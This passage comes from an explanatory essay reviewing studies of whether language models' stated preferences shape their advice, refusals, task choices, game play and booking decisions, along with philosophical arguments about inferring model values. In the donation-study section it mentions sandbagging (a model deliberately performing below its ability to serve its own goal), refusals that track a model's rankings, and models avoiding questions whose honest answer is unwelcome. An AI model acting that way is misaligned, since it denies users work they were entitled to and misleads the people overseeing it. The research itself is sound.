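On its own, this result could mean that the judges couldn't recognize better work, or that the models couldn't produce it. So Zhou and Ackerman ran other comparisons with the same tasks and the same kind of judging.

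| One prompt | The other prompt | How often work from the first prompt won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for maximum effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |
| High-ranked outcome | Ordinary prompt from the effort comparison | 48.6% |

In the effort comparison, both prompts included the same promise to fund a treatment at a children's hospital, so only the appeal differed. The appeal's success shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges noticed when they did. The appeal also made essays 17 words longer on average, compared with 0.3 words for a high-ranked outcome, and length doesn't depend on the judges' opinions.

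The comparison with harmful outcomes shows that the sentence about the sponsor could affect the work, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The last row suggests that the models weren't already doing their best for the low-ranked outcomes, since the appeal for effort easily beat the ordinary prompt, while high-ranked outcomes didn't beat it. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either, and a bigger gap between two outcomes in a model's ranking didn't reliably lead to a bigger difference in quality.

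### Weak or implausible incentives

A small effect could still have gone unnoticed. The judges picked a winner in only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-ranked outcomes and called the rest ties. Work for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, so its wins exceeded its losses by about 1 percent of all comparisons. At the top of the margin of error, the difference would be about 3 percent.

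Another objection is that the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. A person who suspects that a competition is fake has no reason to try harder. Harmful outcomes did make the work worse in the same kind of prompt, which suggests that the models believed what they were told. But developers train models not to help with harmful projects, and this training could affect a model's work whether or not it treats the project as real. The result is good evidence that the models took account of the sentence, but weaker evidence that they believed it.

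The low-ranked outcomes may also have been too good to make the models work less hard. On three of the four lists, even the worst outcome saved a life. Someone who would rather save 1,000 people than one might still do their best to save one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and Ackerman also compared outcomes of different utility with no outcome, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't improve the work. They didn't include the harmful outcomes in the models' rankings, but the models would presumably have put them very low. So models may do worse work when they strongly disprefer the outcome, even if they don't do better work when they prefer it. To separate this from the effect of safety training, we would need to test outcomes that a model ranks very low but wasn't trained to avoid.

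A preference can also guide decisions without affecting effort. A conscientious translator might never donate to a politician, yet translate that politician's speeches as carefully as anyone else's. In Sen's terms, this is commitment, because the translator has a reason to do good work besides wanting the client to succeed. Developers train language models to work well for whoever is using them, which could have a similar effect. If so, equally good essays wouldn't show that a model has no preference between the outcomes. We would have to look at decisions where the model has more freedom to favour one side.

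### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute looked at both kinds of behaviour in five unnamed leading models. The models compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and also ranked 36 of them in a single answer. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

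In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The advice closely followed the models' own rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models instead divided an imaginary $100,000 among the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

This is strong evidence that the rankings carry over to advice, but "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are very similar questions. A model that has learned which charities people admire could answer both the same way without wanting any of them to get the money. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own rankings. The advice still matters to users, who may not know that the model has a ranking.

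The models' refusals are harder to explain this way, since nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five refused to give donation advice more often when the recipients ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When three of the models refused to advise on recipients in the top quarter of their rankings, they nearly always said that the choice was a personal one, but they said this only 51 to 61 percent of the time for the bottom quarter, where they more often appealed to neutrality.

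We can't conclude that the preferences caused the refusals, because controversy might explain both. If developers discouraged a model from taking sides, it might rank a controversial organization low and also avoid discussing it. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that they found correlations but did not establish causes.

To test performance, researchers asked the models to answer yes-or-no questions about short passages. They told the models that the user was in a competition and would donate any winnings to a named recipient. Two models answered more accurately for recipients they preferred, one tended to answer less accurately for them, and two showed no clear relationship. Even for the model with the strongest positive relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for the most preferred.

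The researchers also tried longer tasks, including cybersecurity challenges, in which models used web searches and computer tools. They found no effect of the models' preferences, but they tested only each model's five favourite and five least favourite recipients, and had too few trials to detect a small effect.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on performance. Training models to be helpful may stop their preferences from affecting their work, or the preferences may be shallow associations that were never likely to affect it. The difference matters for safety because, if helpfulness training holds the preferences back, they could have more influence in a model with less of that training, or in a situation where it is unclear what being helpful requires. The researchers suggest comparing models with different amounts of this training. They were interested in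 whether preferences affect performance because a model might one day engage in *sandbagging*, deliberately performing below its ability to serve some goal of its own. They did not test for sandbagging directly, and they kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so we can learn little from the results about deliberate strategies.

### Choosing a task and doing it well

Some evidence suggests that models do better work on tasks they say they prefer. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. In other sessions, they told the models to choose one of two tasks and do it. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the one it turned down. Ratings given beforehand also predicted the quality of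 the finished work, with a correlation of 0.33 between the ratings and another model's assessment.

This correlation is across different tasks, and a model may give higher ratings to tasks it can do well. The tasks ranged from explaining computer code to counting from one to a billion, and a low rating for the counting task could be a sensible prediction that the model would do it badly. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what the model's success would pay for.

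In some tests, Nahum and colleagues also kept the task the same and added a sentence before it. A promise of $1,000 made models more likely to choose a task, but promises and encouragement improved the work only in some cases. For all but one model, threatening a loss of money had more effect than promising a gain. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference, so there was "no point in trying hard", reliably made the work worse. But that is close to telling it to do less, so it resembles Zhou and Ackerman's appeals for effort more than their incentives. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because in both, telling a model how hard to try changed the quality of its work, while promising it something good had little or no reliable effect.

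In *AI Revealed Preferences*, 20 models also had to start on whatever task they chose. In one experiment, they chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. If a model were free to choose what to answer, this could deprive a user of useful advice.

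In another part of the study, the researchers let the models write about anything they wanted, then constructed questions that would lead to similar texts. Given a choice between these questions and ones people had asked online, the models nearly always chose the constructed ones. The models had not been asked to rank anything while writing freely, yet what they wrote predicted what they chose.

According to the study, having to do the chosen task gives a model a stake in its choice, much as paying people according to their choices does in economic experiments. But we already know why people care about payment, and a person who spends an hour sorting words could have spent it on something else. We don't know that a model gives up anything comparable. The requirement does show that a model's choices affect what it goes on to produce, but the study didn't compare the quality of the work, so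 we can't tell whether the model does better work on the tasks it prefers.

### From questionnaires to games

Models may also choose differently when the outcome depends on another player. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three models 15 sets of questions about sharing money and protecting the environment, most adapted from experiments with people. The models also played three games in which helping the other player or the environment could cost them money. In each game, the model was given the rule the other player would follow.

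Suppose a model in one of these games can keep a token worth 1, or contribute it to a common project that returns 0.6 to the model and 0.8 to its partner. Let *a*, from 0 to 1, be the weight the model gives to its partner's money, and 1 − *a* the weight it gives to its own. If we ignore inequality and the environment, keeping the token is worth 1 − *a*, and contributing it is worth 0.6(1 − *a*) + 0.8*a*. Contributing is better whenever *a* is more than one third, so a model with equal weights should contribute (0.7 against 0.5), while one that cares only about its own money should keep the token (1 against 0.6).

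When the models had no instructions about what to value, their answers to the questions suggested an *a* of about one half, but their choices in the games suggested an *a* close to zero. They also gave less weight to the environment in the games.

A model might keep its tokens because it plans badly, even if it cares about its partner. Abels and colleagues therefore jointly estimated the models' preferences, planning, and tendency to choose at random. They also looked separately at the last round of each game, when there was nothing left to plan for. The models still earned more for themselves than their answers to the questions had predicted.

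The models' choices may have depended partly on how the task was described. A question about dividing money may suggest being fair, while a game may suggest winning, and models also became less generous when researchers disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. Each of the three games had only one wording, so we can't tell how much of the change came from having a partner and how much from the description. We therefore can't yet conclude that the games revealed what the models really value and the questions didn't.

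A model's choices in one game did predict its choices in another fairly well. A description of its preferences and decision-making fitted to one game generally predicted its choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that it followed its instructions perfectly. But in these comparisons the researchers had told the models what to care about, so the consistency across games came partly from those instructions.

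### The costs of a wrong diagnosis

The models in the games knew from the rules how their partners would behave. In many decisions, a model has to form its own beliefs about the facts, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked for those beliefs separately. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked how likely each patient was to have a certain condition. In other sessions, the models diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy, or deferred the decision.

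The researchers used the probabilities and decisions to estimate the penalty each model attached to different results. Suppose the penalty is 4 for missing an illness, 1 for wrongly diagnosing one, and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is *p*, the expected penalty is 4*p* for calling the patient healthy and 1 − *p* for calling the patient ill. A model with these penalties should say "healthy" when *p* is below 12.5 percent, "ill" when it is above 50 percent, and defer in between.

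The researchers also asked the models what costs they would use, for the task in general and for particular patients. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's stated probabilities, predicted the model's decision.

| Model | Costs stated for the task | Costs stated for the patient | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
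| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The inferred costs fit better than the stated costs for every model, though only barely for Llama 4 Scout. But the inferred costs had an advantage, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the same decisions counted in the table. Some of those decisions were also easy to fit, because the models almost always deferred in several settings, and any set of costs with a low enough cost for deferring will reproduce that.

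In a harder test, the researchers predicted something they hadn't used to estimate the costs. They told the models to adopt particular costs and predicted how much this would improve the models' decisions, judged by those costs. They predicted a larger improvement when a model's inferred costs differed more from the new ones in ways that affected its decisions. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements, so the inferred costs helped predict how the models would respond to an instruction.

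The same method failed when the researchers gave the models accurate probabilities and assumed that the inferred costs would stay the same. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was then −0.26. Seeing a probability made the models more willing to commit to a diagnosis, as if deferring had become more costly. A person who treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm has no obvious reason to change that view after learning how likely the illness is. The inferred costs therefore seem to describe how a model decides under a particular prompt, and may not hold under another.

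Models' explanations of their decisions can be unreliable too. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four qualities, such as safety and effectiveness for drugs. They used a model's choices in 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave each quality, then used those weights to predict its choices in 100 new ones. About 80 percent of the predictions were right, but the quality the model named as most important matched the one that contributed most to the predicted choice only 61 percent of the time.

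The method may cause some of the mismatches, because it assumes that a model adds up the weighted qualities. If a model rejects any drug with low safety and otherwise picks the more effective one, it could correctly name safety as its reason even though effectiveness gets the larger fitted weight. Freedman and Toni got similar results with other ways of modelling the choices, so the assumption probably doesn't explain all of the mismatches. The new problems were very similar to the old ones, so the 80 percent figure doesn't show that the weights would predict what a model does in a different task.

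## Whose values do a language model's choices express?

A model may give safety the most weight when choosing between two drugs because it cares about patients, because its developers trained it to be cautious about medicine, or because it assumes that the user wants the safer drug. All three can lead to the same choices, so the weights fitted to those choices can't show which explanation is right.

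Suppose a travel assistant always books a hotel room with free cancellation, even when it costs more. The table lists five possible explanations and, for each, a change that should lead the model to book the cheaper room.

| Why the model books the refundable room | What should make it book the cheaper one |
|---|---|
| It values keeping travellers' plans flexible | Learning that the hotel never pays refunds |
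| Developers trained it to avoid commitments that users can't undo | Training without that rule |
| The prompt tells it to play a cautious travel agent | A prompt that tells it to play a reckless one |
| It predicts that most people would take the refundable room | Learning that most people take the cheaper one |
| It thinks this user wants a refundable room | Learning that this user would rather save money |

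One change is rarely enough to show whose values a model's choice expresses, because a model that cares about travellers would also book the cheaper room for someone who wanted it. A better test would be to tell the model that most people pay for free cancellation but this user never does. A model that predicts what people in general choose should then book the refundable room, while a model that estimates its user's wishes should book the cheaper one. That estimate may be wrong, like Frisch's guess about which cake his wife preferred.

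The explanations can also work together. If developers train a model to give users what they want, it may fall back on what most people want when it knows nothing about the user. A preference produced by training can still be the model's own, since people also get many of their values from their upbringing. We learn more by checking whether the preference persists when the user, role and instructions change, and whether it affects anything else the model does. The incentive experiments, in which models worked no better for outcomes they ranked highly, tested only whether preferences affect other behavior.

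### Booking a room for someone else

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave three models 240 choices between two hotel rooms. They wrote in the prompt that the user relied on the model to make all their decisions. The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night and differed in six other features, such as the view and access to a club with breakfast and evening cocktails.

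The researchers gave each room a score based on its features, and fitted the scores so that a model was more likely to pick the room with the higher score. They then calculated how much a model would pay for a feature. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, club access raised a room's score by about 19.9 points and each extra Hong Kong dollar of price lowered it by about 0.0234, so access was worth 19.9 / 0.0234, or about HK$850. The table compares some of these amounts with those from an earlier study of people choosing rooms at a Hong Kong hotel.

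| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 | HK$771 |
| Club access | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 | HK$437 |
| Free cancellation | HK$1,616 | HK$712 | HK$439 | HK$122 |

The gap doesn't show that the models were applying values of their own, because they may have been predicting what people would pay and doing it badly. We could test this by asking each model what a typical guest would pay and comparing its answer with its choices. Swapping the order of the rooms also changed some of the amounts. Llama's figure for the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193, while GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365.

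Information about the user greatly changed Gemini's choices. When the prompt described a student who wanted to spend as little as possible, Gemini always took the cheaper room. When it described a business traveller whose company was paying and wanted them to be comfortable, the value Gemini's choices implied for club access rose to HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. The figure is so high because Gemini almost ignored the price, which is reasonable when the user isn't paying. It therefore shouldn't be read as a sign that Gemini itself values club access.

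The models also responded to examples of the user's past choices. If the user had taken the more expensive room three times, the amount the models would pay for club access rose by a factor of 6 to 10. If the user had taken the cheaper room three times, the amounts they would pay generally fell. These results fit the idea that the models were estimating what the user wanted, though not always well. For example, after one example of the user choosing the cheaper room, GPT-4o would pay more for nearly every feature.

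Reusens and colleagues also warn that hotels could influence the models by describing a feature at greater length. Removing the mention of breakfast and cocktails roughly halved the value the models placed on club access. Mentioning famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value they placed on the view, or raised it further. Part of this may be a framing effect, but the longer descriptions also contain new facts. A traveller who learns that the club serves breakfast has a reason to pay more for access.

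### Following other people

We have better evidence that a model can predict people's choices when researchers ask it to answer as a person would. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in things like income, age at death, family and work. The researchers hadn't yet published the human answers, so GPT-5.4 could not have learned them in training.

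Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 matched a person's choice about 66 percent of the time when it answered directly, and about 68 percent when it reasoned first. It matched people more often than another person did partly because its answers were less random. After allowing for this, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.4 picked the life most people preferred in 86 to 92 percent of pairs.

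GPT-5.4 seems to have predicted what a typical person would choose, because its predictions hardly improved when the researchers added details about the individual, including their attitudes to money, work and risk. When it answered directly, though, the order of the stories affected its answers about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. The study doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 also predicts human choices when someone asks for its own preferences.

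In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) did ask models for their own preferences. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, about two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which people could exchange one for one. In half the sessions, they told the models that people preferred Tenits, for example by taking 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, and in the other half they told them the reverse. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

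When the sure amount was 10, following the crowd required no sacrifice, and 37.5 percent of sessions took the sure amount in the popular currency but not in the other. When the sure amount was only 5, 17 percent still did so. This is hard to justify even if Tanas are worthless, because the lottery then gives an even chance of 10 Tenits, which averages 5, the same as the sure amount. A dislike of risk could explain taking the sure 5 Tenits, but only if the chooser values Tanas very little.

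People might prefer Tenits because more shops accept them, so their preferences could still be useful evidence. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore described choices that gave no such evidence, such as people taking 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, which anyone who valued the currencies equally would do. But the models favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before, and in its explanations GPT-4o always treated the choices as a preference for that currency.

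The models' stated preferences depended on what they thought people preferred, even when they were wrong. This could happen if a model predicts human choices or if it defers to them. The result is weaker evidence about preferences a model already has, because no model could have had a settled opinion about invented money. A follow-up experiment could tell a model that most people favour an outcome it usually ranks low, and check whether its ranking changes.

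Yechiam and Tarabeih also studied *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 times as heavily after reading one that reported almost none. With a weight of 1.79, it would refuse an even chance of winning $6 or losing $4, because 1.79 × 4 is more than 6, but with a weight of 1.04 it would accept. The researchers call this mimicry of a bias, but they instructed the models in the prompt to answer using only the information provided, which a model could reasonably have taken as a request to answer like the people in the paper.

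In another experiment, the models read about a made-up study of people's gambles. They copied the participants' choices about equally whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583. A careful forecaster would trust the larger study more, so if the models were predicting what people in general would do, they did it crudely.

### Dividing money on someone's behalf

A model may choose an equal split because it has learned that equal splits are appropriate. But people may expect different behavior from a model than from a person. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 people in Britain about a dictator game, in which one player divides £10 and the other has to accept the result. Some participants rated how appropriate divisions made by a person were, and others rated the same divisions made by a language model on a person's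 behalf. Participants could earn a bonus for giving the most common answer, so their ratings measured what they thought others found appropriate.

Both groups rated the equal split highest. But when a model made the choice, the equal split scored about 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 to 1, and 8 of the 11 possible divisions got lower ratings. This is chooser dependence, since the same division seemed less appropriate when a model chose it. Some participants may have disliked a person handing over the decision at all.

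In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged choices in the ultimatum game, where refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing. Overall, they found it no less appropriate for a model to refuse an offer for its user than for a person to refuse one, though Niszczota and Antoniou had expected them to object to the model refusing. Suppose a model turns down £2 out of £10. It may be following a rule against unfair offers, or it may be predicting that its user would rather have nothing than be treated unfairly. To tell which, we could have the user say beforehand that they would be glad of £2, and see whether the model still refuses.

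These experiments measured people's expectations, and no model had to divide any money. They show that a model trained on human judgements could learn one standard for people and another for models. But an equal split doesn't reveal which standard a model is following, because it is the preferred choice under both. The way a model's choices change with the user's instructions reveals more. Mistral Small 3.1 offered much less when it advised a player than when it played the role itself, so it was evidently not following a simple rule that everyone should split equally.

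### The character and the actor

*The persona selection model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an actor or author who can produce many characters. In its first stage of training, the model learns to imitate the people and fictional characters in its data. Developers then refine one character, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. If this is right, "the model's own values" could mean the Assistant's values or those of whatever is playing the Assistant.

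In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested how personas affect a model's preferences and internal activity. They had Google's Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and estimated a utility for each task from its choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the model's internal activity. When they told Gemma to play an evil character, its utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the Assistant character, so the two characters tended slightly toward opposite choices.

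The probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil character's utilities. This is a weak relationship, accounting for about 6 percent of the variation, but a probe that had learned only what the Assistant likes should have done worse. The result suggests that the two characters partly share a way of representing what they prefer. The probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones for the Assistant and below them for the evil character.

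The researchers also changed the activity directly, strengthening the pattern the probe had found for one task and weakening the pattern for the other. Averaged over six personas, Gemma chose a given task about 5 percent of the time when they weakened its pattern and about 95 percent of the time when they strengthened it. This result goes further than earlier probes of models' preferences because it shows that changing the activity changed the choice.

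The pattern might still represent how well a task fits the instructions rather than any liking for the task. Gilg and colleagues reply that strengthening the pattern can make Gemma choose a task that goes against its assigned character. But if the pattern represents fit, strengthening it might make Gemma treat an unsuitable task as suitable, and so choose it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the pattern affects choices than evidence of what the pattern represents.

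The researchers found no clear sign of a preference that stayed the same across all the personas. If the model had strong values of its own behind every character, we might expect some trace of them. But seven personas are a small sample, and the results did not fully carry over to Qwen 3.5 122B, a larger model, where changing the activity had no comparable effect on choices. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, instead of just telling it to play one, they could learn almost nothing about the sadist's preferences from a probe for the Assistant.

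### One pattern of behaviour, many sets of wants

Even a record of what a model does under every prompt would not be enough to identify its values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, while studying how a machine could learn what people want. They divide a chooser into a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into behaviour, including any mistakes, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

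The table applies their argument to the travel assistant that always books refundable rooms.

| Score for a refundable room | Score for other rooms | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| 0 | 0 | Books refundable rooms, whatever the scores |

All three rows produce the same bookings. The second describes a chooser like Sen's person who always does the opposite of what would achieve their aims. The third could describe a model that copies what people do without caring about the result. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the scores.

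Preferring simple explanations is not enough to rule out the stranger ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner. We can reproduce the behaviour from any such program by running the planner on the reward function. A few more instructions can turn that behaviour into an explanation like those in the first or third row, so these explanations are always close to the simplest available. Reversing both the scores and the planner also takes only a few instructions, so an explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

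They also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation we would find sensible is usually longer than the strange ones, because it has to include both what the chooser wants and when, and by how much, the chooser falls short of getting it.

People infer what others value from their behaviour every day. Nobody thinks that a runner who trains for years and wins a marathon was trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that we can't learn them from behaviour alone. We have good reason to apply them to other people, who are much like us. But a language model can describe a love of hiking without ever having hiked, so it is less clear which of these assumptions apply to it.

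The theorem covers only evidence from behaviour, so facts about a model's training or internal activity could help, but they also need interpreting. For example, someone could defend the second row by saying that the pattern in Gemma represents dislike and that Gemma seeks out what it dislikes. We reject this because we assume that a system doesn't normally work against its own wants.

### When the best explanation is the answer

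Some philosophers think that the best interpretation of a chooser's behaviour fully determines what it wants. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held that having beliefs and desires just means that one's behaviour, including speech, makes sense as rational given them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this view, called *interpretationism*, to language models. On their account, a model has beliefs and desires if these explain its behaviour well, even if it isn't conscious.

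Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version in which such desires are real. They argue that we should accept a model's desires as real if they are part of the best theory of its behaviour, just as geologists accept that tectonic plates exist because plates are part of the best theory of the Earth's crust. Researchers can then treat the five explanations of the hotel bookings as competing theories, and keep whichever accounts for the most behaviour across users, roles and prompts.

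Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a problem for this approach. If the best interpretation is the one that makes a chooser look most rational, it may explain as little as the utility function that made the twitching robot a perfect maximizer. Interpretationists therefore need a stricter standard for a good explanation. They could require the desires to cover many situations and to work together with beliefs, so that telling the model refunds are worthless changes its bookings in a predictable way. This requirement is sensible, but it is also one of the assumptions that we can't infer from behaviour.

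The stability of the behaviour also matters. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representing the world. It is more tentative about whether models have desires, because that depends on whether their outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. The Assistant's rankings of very different outcomes are fairly stable, but the amounts models would pay for hotel features are much less so.

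An interpreter must also decide which choices to interpret. A desire to do harm may explain the choices Gemma makes as the evil character. But Gemma's choices across all prompts may be better explained by its playing whichever character the prompt calls for. We would then learn no more about Gemma's desires from the evil character's choices than we learn about an actor from the lies he tells as Iago.

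### Judging the role instead

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions the assumptions, common in AI safety research, that a utility function can represent what a person values and that a system should act to satisfy that person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, often while deciding, and that these preferences change with the situation. They also deny that a rational agent must have a single utility function that covers everything.

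They propose that the people a system affects agree on standards for its role, such as being a good assistant, and that developers build the system to meet them. By this measure, a travel assistant needn't put a fixed price on club access. It should prioritize comfort when a company is paying for it, and price when a student is short of money. It should also allow that someone who took expensive rooms at an employer's expense may not want to pay for them on holiday. A model that ignored these differences might choose more consistently but be a worse assistant.

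The proposal has its own difficulties. People disagree about what a good assistant should do, for instance when a user wants something unwise, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to settle such disputes. A good assistant also has to find out what its user wants, so preferences still matter even if they are no longer the final standard.

We also cannot tell why a model meets the standard just from knowing that it does. Two travel assistants might serve every customer equally well, one because it has learned to help whoever is using it and the other because it imitates good travel agents. If a customer asked for something no travel agent had dealt with, the first would still have a reason to work out what would help, but the second would have no example to follow.
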